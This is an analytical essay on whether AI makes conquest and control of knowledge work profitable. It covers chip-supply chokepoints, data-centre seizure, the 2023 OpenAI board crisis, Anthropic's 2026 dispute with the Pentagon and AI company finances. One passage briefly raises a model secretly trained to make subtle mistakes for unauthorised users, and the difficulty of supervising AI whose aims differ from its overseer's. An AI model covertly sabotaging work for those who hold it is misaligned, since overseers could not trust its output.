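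TSMC depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. ASML told the Dutch government that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. TSMC can also disable them, according to the South China Morning Post's version of the report, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. The report relied on anonymous sources, so outsiders can't judge how quickly this would work or whether an invader could get the machines running again.

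An invader would have trouble running the factories even if the switch failed. ASML is the only company that makes tools for the most advanced chips, and it would presumably stop sending spare parts and engineers. The factories also need chemicals and materials from abroad, and staff who can work out why a machine has started producing faulty chips. Those employees have the same protection as the engineers of occupied France, because a soldier who orders them to work can't tell whether they have really looked for the fault.

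Human-level AI might weaken this barrier by learning to do the work of the staff, and eventually by designing replacements for the Dutch machines. But the invader would need that AI, and enough chips to run it, before the captured factory was working. An invader without them would still need the cooperation of the people it had just conquered, and a country with plenty of both has less reason to invade for chips.

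### Which of Brooks's doubts apply to machines?

Some of Brooks's reasons for doubting that a knowledge economy is worth conquering lose most of their force when machines do the thinking.

Flight protects software better than it protects people, but it protects hardware less well because chips cannot leave on their own. A skilled worker with a family might need weeks to leave, while a data centre operator who has prepared can have the same model running abroad within minutes and can delete the local copy. Owners who have not prepared may save nothing, as the loss of data in Bahrain suggests.

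Chips are much easier to move than a skilled population. They are small and valuable, and they work just as well in another country. If AI can run and repair the equipment, the people who used to do so don't need to be moved with it.

Supervision also becomes easier. An official can't see what a human analyst is thinking, but he can record everything an AI system writes, give the same task to five copies and compare the answers. He can repeat the task as often as he likes, paying only for electricity and chips. But he still needs some way to recognise a good answer, and he can't be certain that the previous owner didn't train the system to make subtle mistakes for unauthorised users. If AI systems had aims that differed from his, supervising them would raise the same problem as supervising human analysts whose aims differ from his.

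A conqueror still can't convince investors that their profits are safe. If he seizes a data centre, he gets the chips inside it but has to pay for the next generation himself. In the Gulf, the threat of destruction has already had some effect without any conquest. A 5% annual chance of losing a $50 billion data centre is an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year, which the owner has to cover through insurance, air defences or lower profits.

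Investors have been cautious so far but have mostly stayed. Major AI construction worth more than $100 billion has generally continued in the Gulf, EnterpriseAM reports, although insurance costs have risen sharply and boards have grown more careful about committing new money. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, $2 billion of it new. But OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi complex, according to sources in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. The war had harmed only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres by mid-March, according to figures from the research firm DC Byte in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). Investors would probably have been much more frightened if an army had seized some of them.

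To make its AI harder to hit after Iranian attacks, the UAE is likely to replace its single 26-square-kilometre campus with data centres across the country, and officials are considering underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Dispersal also makes capture harder, since an invader would have to take several sites instead of one. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, will probably still be built in one place, with some added protection.

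The strongest remaining barrier is the spread of production over many countries, mainly because of chips. Someone who seizes weights and data centres can use them for a few years, but replacing the chips requires Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and designs from American companies such as Nvidia. Brooks points out that the attacker's own companies may also depend on foreign partners that his army destroys. A country that invaded Taiwan could lose the chips for its own cars, phones and weapons, as well as cutting off its enemy's supply.

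### The falling cost of occupation

Holding territory has usually taken a lot of soldiers, and soldiers get more expensive as a country gets richer. Gartzke thinks this labour cost helped end European colonialism. Bombers and submarines are of little use for controlling a crowd, so powerful states found it cheaper to let local dictators keep control. Machines that patrol streets and guard buildings could make occupation attractive again, and he suggests that a state might run an occupation from a distance.

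Gartzke argues in a set of slides, *Democracy and Robots*, that a state can make, buy or take what it wants, and prefers to take it when taking is cheap. He expects states to target weakly defended places, more often because their governments are uncooperative than because of their goods. He adds that some of these places may become so cheap to govern that a state takes what it used to trade for.

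In the earlier example, an occupation uses 100,000 soldiers who could have produced $10 billion a year at home, while the territory yields only $5 billion. If machines can do each soldier's job for $10,000 a year, the cost falls to $1 billion and the occupier gains $4 billion. The occupier would keep the territory unless he could make or buy what it yields for less than $1 billion.

In his slides, Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks a government has to reward because it cannot coerce it. Human-level AI would remove much of that exception by moving the work into machines. Occupying a country would be cheap at a time when more of its income came from things that soldiers or robots can hold. Together, these changes are a stronger reason to expect more conquest than either would be alone.

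But Gartzke's prediction is still largely untested. Iran had attacked the UAE with more than 2,800 drones and missiles by mid-September, but these damaged property from a distance. Policing a hostile city with machines every day is much harder. Gartzke also expects automated wars to drag on. A country that has lost all its robots can still refuse to give in, and it can attack the occupier's civilians when there are no soldiers to shoot at.

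Such a refusal matters less if the occupier wants things rather than cooperation, because conquest, by Gartzke's own distinction, does not need the victim's agreement. An occupier who wants copper and can run the mine with his own machines doesn't need the miners to accept defeat, but he does have to stop them from blowing up the railway. A defeated enemy with a few drones could also still reach his data centres at home.

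Gartzke also expects the winner of an automated war to want to capture or destroy the loser's industry, since military power would come more from factories than from people. Destroying AI infrastructure is often easier than capturing it, because a state that fears an enemy's data centres can remove the threat with drones without learning how to run the equipment.

### Deterrence and owners who destroy first

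An obvious objection is that a country with nuclear weapons can threaten any invader with ruin, and most of the leading AI companies are in two such countries, the United States and China. Trying to conquer Silicon Valley would be suicidal, however valuable its property. Taiwan and the UAE have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on allies to risk a nuclear war for them.

The events of 2026 suggest that nuclear deterrence protects territory better than buildings. Russia has thousands of warheads, yet Ukrainian drones hit data centres in six Russian regions in October. The Straits Times reports that the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. Nuclear threats are also a poor defence against someone copying weights, because the victim may not know who did it and few governments would start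 a nuclear war over a stolen file.

Owners can also make seizure pointless by destroying the asset first. This is easiest with weights, because the owner can erase the copy in a threatened building and keep another elsewhere. Destroying a chip factory is a much bigger sacrifice, and TSMC's managers might hesitate to ruin their company while they still had a chance of running it under a new government. ASML has less to lose in Taiwan, so an invader would have more reason to believe that it would use its switch to disable the chipmaking machines there.

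The threat to disable the machines deters only an attacker who wants to use the factory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* notes that China might invade just to deprive its main competitor of chips. Suppose a state would gain $100 billion from having the factories in working order and $30 billion from a rival's loss of them. If the owners are certain to disable the machines, the gain from invading falls from $130 billion to $30 billion, but the owners themselves help cause the rival's loss. Export controls strengthen this motive, because a country that can't buy the best chips or the machines that make them gives up less when the factories stop.

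A government can obtain compute on its own territory with much less destruction than a foreign army, which would have to fight its way to the machines and then guard them. After the strikes on Russian data centres, President Vladimir Putin issued a decree ordering private operators to set aside 10% of their capacity for Russian information services within ten days, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). The operators still own the equipment and may keep using the reserved capacity, but they must hand it over within 24 hours if a government commission tells them to.

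## OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026: who controls an AI company?

The four-step argument treats the holder of an AI system as a single party. But in an AI company, directors can dismiss the chief executive, employees can leave, investors expect profits, and a government makes the laws that bind them all. Which of them can make the final decision matters little while they agree. In November 2023, the board and staff of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, clashed. In 2026, the American government clashed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over how the military could use Claude.

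### The staff revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been candid with it. Soon afterwards the directors informed Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, but not other investors, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. OpenAI's own managers found out from the public announcement. By the end of the day the company's president, Greg Brockman, three senior researchers and dozens of other employees had resigned.

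On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear interim chief executive. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to join them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Their open letter called on the directors to resign and bring Altman back. About 500 people signed it at first, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the number at 747 of 770 staff, or 97%, by the end of the day. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed too, although he had set up the call in which Altman learned of his dismissal. Three directors resisted at first, but Altman was back as chief executive within days.

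The board legally controlled OpenAI and its model weights, and the employees could not lawfully have taken a copy to Microsoft. If everyone who signed had left, the directors would have kept one of the best models in the world and 23 people to improve it. They would have been in much the same position as someone who steals a model but can't build the next one. OpenAI's value beyond its current models depended on the people who would build new ones.

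In Brynjolfsson's terms, the employees and the board each controlled an asset the other could not do without, but the employees could also go to Microsoft, which had money, chips and a job offer for them. The board could not find 700 experienced replacements over a weekend. This is good evidence that even a company whose main product is a file of model weights has to bargain for knowledge work.

The employees needed Microsoft, however. AI researchers can do little without compute, and few companies have enough of it to take on a whole laboratory. If Microsoft had sided with the board, the threat to leave would have been much weaker. The staff also had to act together, since a board can replace a tenth of its engineers. The case is a caution for people who hope that employees will restrain a reckless AI company, because these employees used their power to restore a chief executive against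 the directors whose job was to supervise him.

### Does the company still need its researchers?

Threatening to leave gives employees power only while the company needs them, and AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had practically solved the test. Reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to study, but it used to take up a lot of a junior researcher's time.

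In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's own AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so if Claude tends to overstate its contribution, its ratings may have the same bias. The company also had a commercial interest in a high figure, because it sold shares to the public two months later. If the same bias affected both months, the rise is more informative than the level. Even if the 26% is accurate, it could consist of the easiest work.

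Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why automating part of a job can leave the rest of the staff in a strong position. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

*speed-up* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Partial automation could give a few employees more bargaining power than they have now, while most of their colleagues lose theirs. If Claude could instantly do 26% of the work, measured in hours, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the other 74%. If AI did 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the speed-up would be about 9, and nearly all the remaining time would go to the people doing the last tenth. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If the reviewers walked out, AI-written code would pile up unchecked.

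Anthropic considers it possible that companies of 100 people will do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower ratio, the 23 people at OpenAI who had not signed the letter could have done the work of 2,300, three times the entire staff, if they had the right skills. The people who left could have used AI at Microsoft to build a competitor, but the board could still have run OpenAI, which it could not expect to do on that Monday. With human-level AI, the directors would not have needed even the 23 who had not signed.

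### Anthropic's refusal

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

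On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, said the two threats contradicted each other, since a product can hardly be both a danger to the military and essential to it.

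Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this order would have stopped cloud companies that sold to the military from renting chips to Anthropic, so Anthropic could have lost its compute as well as its customers.

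The Pentagon already had a good deal of control over the copies of Claude on its own systems. Anthropic could not change them, shut them down or see what officials asked them, and it had no technical means of enforcing the two contractual restrictions. But those copies would not improve by themselves, so the Pentagon needed Anthropic to train and deliver better ones. Anthropic's power over the Pentagon was therefore similar to the power OpenAI's employees had over their board, because both could refuse to produce future models.

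### What the government could compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. When Hegseth made his threat, Congress had last extended the act through September 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between its powers. The government can put its orders ahead of other customers', which it does regularly and which nobody disputed. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions it chooses. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium in the Korean War but have hardly used it since, so its limits are unclear.

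If the government had demanded the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could have argued that it wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that it didn't sell such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks neither argument is certain to win, though the wording on allocation arguably favours the government. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and by default companies can reject orders for items they don't supply. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment if courts regard training decisions as expression.

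The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) say the threat to make a company redesign its product's safety features is probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Rozenshtein considers the milder demand more likely. In either case, Hegseth did not need to be certain about the law. Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for help. Fear of having to do so might be enough to make it agree. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by Friday.

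None of this would have given the government Anthropic's income. An order under the Act is still a purchase, and a company can normally refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular payment terms. A government that wants a share of AI profits can tax them without deciding what the AI does. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to decide what Anthropic's AI did, and it was willing to pay for that control.

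The supply chain label keeps a company out instead of forcing it to sell, as the Defense Production Act does. Hegseth applied it in March under two laws. The first, section 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. It does not let him ban the supplier from other agencies, or order defence contractors to boycott it in their unrelated business. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Two courts reached opposite conclusions, partly because of this difference in wording.

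### Two courts, two answers

A judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the ban in March and ruled on it on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. The government's conduct weakened its case. On 2 March an under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model for which the company had cybersecurity uses in mind.

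Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against the risk of managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motives are irrelevant. On that reading, the law seems to cover any developer whose model refuses some requests.

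Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on the possibility of future updates, although the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter copies of its models already in use. That possibility is a weak reason to treat Anthropic as a saboteur, because the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. It better supports a worry about depending on any supplier whose next product might suit the customer less well than the last.

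The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but the ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

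Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed the figure. But it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. A company with that many willing investors can do without the Pentagon's business, but it might not have survived the wider boycott if the courts had allowed it.

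### Should the state have more control?

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies agreed to supervise themselves more closely, but they still own the models and receive the income. Some people think the government should have more power over AI companies than this.

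Hegseth himself argued on democratic grounds that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the armed forces depend on. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to object to that.

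This argument becomes stronger as AI does more of the work. If one company's models did most of a ministry's analysis, drafting and planning, the company's terms of use would restrict the ministry almost as a law does, and the ministry would have no vote on them. But Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised its concerns. A customer with other suppliers can leave, and even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. As long as several companies offer comparable models, one of them can inconvenience a government by refusing but can't veto its plans. Forcing a company to comply would be easier to justify if no other company had AI this good, but a government would also gain the most power by taking control of the company in that case.

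Opponents worry about the effect on other companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that blacklisting Anthropic would show them what the government is willing to do to get its way. Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government doesn't need to take over any company if others accept its terms to avoid being blacklisted. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI. That would answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives without leaving the choice to an official who wants to use the weapons. It would also take time, and Anthropic's objection was that the law on surveillance had fallen behind.

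Employees can resist a government as well as a board. Staff at OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. If the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, the work would have depended on engineers who might disagree with the order, and officials would have had trouble telling whether those engineers were doing their best. As AI takes over more of the research, an official who obtains the weights and the chips could have AI do the retraining and would need far fewer willing people.

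## The AI industry in 2026: who keeps the money?

The last step of the argument is that the income from knowledge work passes to those who control AI. But control of an AI company is worth much less if competitors force it to sell its work at cost. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling enough to allow a first test of this claim, although their models could not yet do nearly all paid cognitive work.

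Suppose a client pays an analyst $1,000 for a short report, and AI could write an equally good one with $10 of compute. A company that was the only supplier of such AI could keep up to $990, but competition from equally good rivals would push the price towards $10 and save the client most of the $990.

Usually one model is somewhat better than the others. Say a rival's report is worth only $900 to the client, and the rival sells it at its cost of $10. The client gains $890 by buying it, so the company with the better model can charge at most $110. That company's rent is $100, which is the difference in what the two reports are worth to the client and has little to do with what the analyst used to earn.

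Compute may also be scarce. If clients want a million reports a month and there are only enough chips to write 100,000, analysts still write the other 900,000 and the price stays near $1,000. The AI companies then bid against each other for chips until the compute for one report costs almost $1,000. They keep very little, and most of the $990 goes to the companies that make or own the chips.

### What the AI companies keep

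The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI have earned and lost. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion | $21 billion |
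| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because it had to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months. Most of this loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge, for which Anthropic paid out no cash. Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and the company had to record a charge as its own rising value made those notes more valuable. Its operating loss was only $693 million, or about 4% of revenue.

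Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its first in the six quarters it disclosed, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that it lost $567 million in the third quarter. Anthropic has roughly broken even this year, so it has paid out nearly all of its revenue. In the first half, it spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure alone.

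A company that breaks even may still be earning rent and spending it on research. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it would probably show a large profit for a few months and then lose its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company already profitable. He points out that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and still has $131 billion, having raised $141 billion from investors.

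OpenAI has published no such accounts, and reports of its 2025 loss differ. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the loss at $21 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts it at about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents that he says the Financial Times verified. Both may be right, since spending of $34 billion less revenue of $13 billion gives an operating loss of $21 billion, and the larger figure probably includes charges like those in Anthropic's accounts.

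The 2026 figures for OpenAI are less reliable because they come from leaks. The Information, a technology news site, put the third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, citing one unnamed source. The Financial Times put it at $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. On either figure, OpenAI's operating loss exceeded its revenue. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

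News reports often give a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In late September the press put OpenAI's at almost $70 billion. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* that investor documents later showed it was close to $50 billion, and attributes the gap to the method of counting. The higher number apparently included everything OpenAI's partners earned from selling its models. If so, customers were paying about $70 billion a year for OpenAI's technology, and the partners were keeping about $20 billion of that money.

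*From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. It also says that OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on OpenAI and Anthropic combined was about 20% in January, nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, and in the mid-30s by early December. These shares are based on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use many companies' models through one account, so they probably exaggerate how easily a typical business changes supplier. But a company that can lose more than 20 percentage points in about two months has little freedom to raise its prices.

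Large customers can also bargain for discounts. Five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. None accounted for more than 10%, so Anthropic could survive losing any one of them.

About 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, and more than a billion people use it for free. OpenAI has begun to show ads, which bring in about $3 billion a year, or less than $3 for each non-paying user. Some of those users now get free advice they would once have bought from a tutor or a lawyer.

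A profitable AI company's income and control may go to different people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company belonging to its seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders but no right to profits. A trust that elects most of the directors has no right to profits either. The founders can still profit through the ordinary shares they own. But outside investors could receive most of the income from Claude and have hardly any say in what it does.

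### What the suppliers keep

AI companies have promised suppliers far more than they earn. Anthropic's named compute contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others total roughly $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at about $800 billion. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need nine years of revenue to pay for the named contracts alone. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion through the end of the decade.

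Much of the money that cloud companies spend on AI goes to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July, $89 billion of it from data centres. That is nearly five times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in the second quarter. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. One would expect a margin that high if compute is scarce and AI companies are bidding against each other for it.

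Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from other companies' investment, and only indirectly from customers who use AI instead of paying analysts. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. They are paying for data centres that they hope customers will later pay to use. If those customers don't come, shareholders and lenders will have paid for the chips from their savings, and no income from knowledge work will have reached Nvidia.

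Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a global fall in technology shares in October, as investors began to doubt that trillions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips would pay off quickly. Some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

High profits on chips also attract competitors. AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia, and Google already makes chips for its own models. Few companies can manufacture advanced chips, so new suppliers take years to catch up, but Nvidia's margin may not outlast the shortage.

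### Falling prices and short leads

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of the cheapest model to reach a given score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a slower fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It attributed a gain of roughly 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and using only open-weight models to limit the effect of competition on prices.

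A company can keep the same margin even as its price falls. If the compute cost of a report falls from $10 to $1 and the price falls from $20 to $2, the company still keeps half of what the client pays. But it now keeps $1 per report instead of $10, so it needs ten times as many orders to earn the same amount.

Customers may also spend more in total even as the price per unit falls. Companies charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose a model in 2024 used 10,000 tokens to answer a question, at $10 per million tokens. The answer cost 10 cents. An AI agent in 2026 might use 5 million tokens to research and write a report, at $2 per million, for $10. The price per token is 80% lower, but the report costs a hundred times as much as the answer. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) notes that harder tasks need more tokens and that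 better models usually cost more per token. The price per token is therefore a poor guide to what a customer pays for a completed task, or to what the AI company keeps.

Open-weight models limit how much the leading companies can charge for older abilities. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model can write the report, the report's price should fall towards the cost of compute. A company with a new model therefore has about four months to earn rent on what only that model can do. In the earlier calculation for a stolen model, a lead that short was worth about one twenty-sixth of a permanent one.

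Customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in a single quarter, even though they could have used free open-weight models that were almost as good. They may have good reasons. If a company's programmers cost $100 an hour, it gains about $17 each time a better model saves one of them ten minutes, which easily justifies spending a few more dollars on tokens. To run an open-weight model, a company also needs its own chips and engineers, or has to rent them from another company.

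Whether the leader profits depends on how long each lead lasts compared with the cost of gaining the next one. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month more than it costs to run, until rivals match it. The company loses $1 billion on each model if its lead lasts four months and makes $3 billion if it lasts eight.

### How little innovators have kept in the past

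The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology American companies kept between 1948 and 2001, and how quickly they lost that share. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving as profit, or pass the saving on to its customers. Nordhaus made his estimates by comparing productivity growth with changes in profits and prices.

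He concluded that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. At first they kept about 7% of the saving, and this profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others copied them. In a simplified version, if α is the initial share, λ the rate at which it shrinks and *r* the discount rate, the innovator's share of the total value is

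*share* = α × *r* / (*r* + λ)

With α at 7%, λ at 20% and *r* at 9%, the share is about 2.2%. On the report that costs $990 less to write, the innovator would keep $69 at first and about $23 after five years. Nearly all the rest would go to clients and their customers.

Nordhaus also estimated that if investors in the internet boom believed internet and computer companies could keep 90% of the value they created, the companies' shares should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Companies had historically kept a far smaller fraction, and share prices collapsed soon afterwards. Investors in AI companies could also be overestimating how much of the value those companies will keep.

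AI companies could keep a higher share, because his estimate is an average over the whole economy outside farming, including thousands of small improvements that rivals copied at once. Only a few companies can build a leading AI model, and they keep its weights secret. But a profit that shrinks by 20% a year lasts much longer than a four-month lead, so AI companies would have to replace the profits they lose on old models with profits from new ones.

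Even a 2.2% share could make someone very rich. If AI one day saved its users $20 trillion a year, about a third of what the world now pays for labour, 2.2% of that would be $440 billion a year. The most profitable technology companies today earn somewhat more than $100 billion a year.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, then for any division of the output into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂,

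*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Railways are the textbook natural monopoly, because a second line between the same two towns costs almost as much as the first and carries hardly any extra passengers. AI is similar in that a model costs a lot to train but little to use. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, considered parts of the AI supply chain to be monopolies or oligopolies already. They also expected network effects, in which data from a product's users improve it, which attracts more users.

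*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) replies that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each report costs $10. To write 100 million reports, one company would spend $2 billion, while two companies that split the work would spend $3 billion between them. The second company raises the total cost by 50% and probably can't survive. For 10 billion reports, one company would spend $101 billion and two would spend $102 billion. Training a second model then adds only about 1% to the total cost, which a rival can cover by being slightly better at anything.

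Goldstein and Salib also argue that catching up is cheap. GPT-4 cost OpenAI about $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib answer that the figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given ability halves every eight months, falling to an eighth after two years. Performance also improves slowly as companies add compute, so a rival can spend far less if it accepts a slightly worse model.

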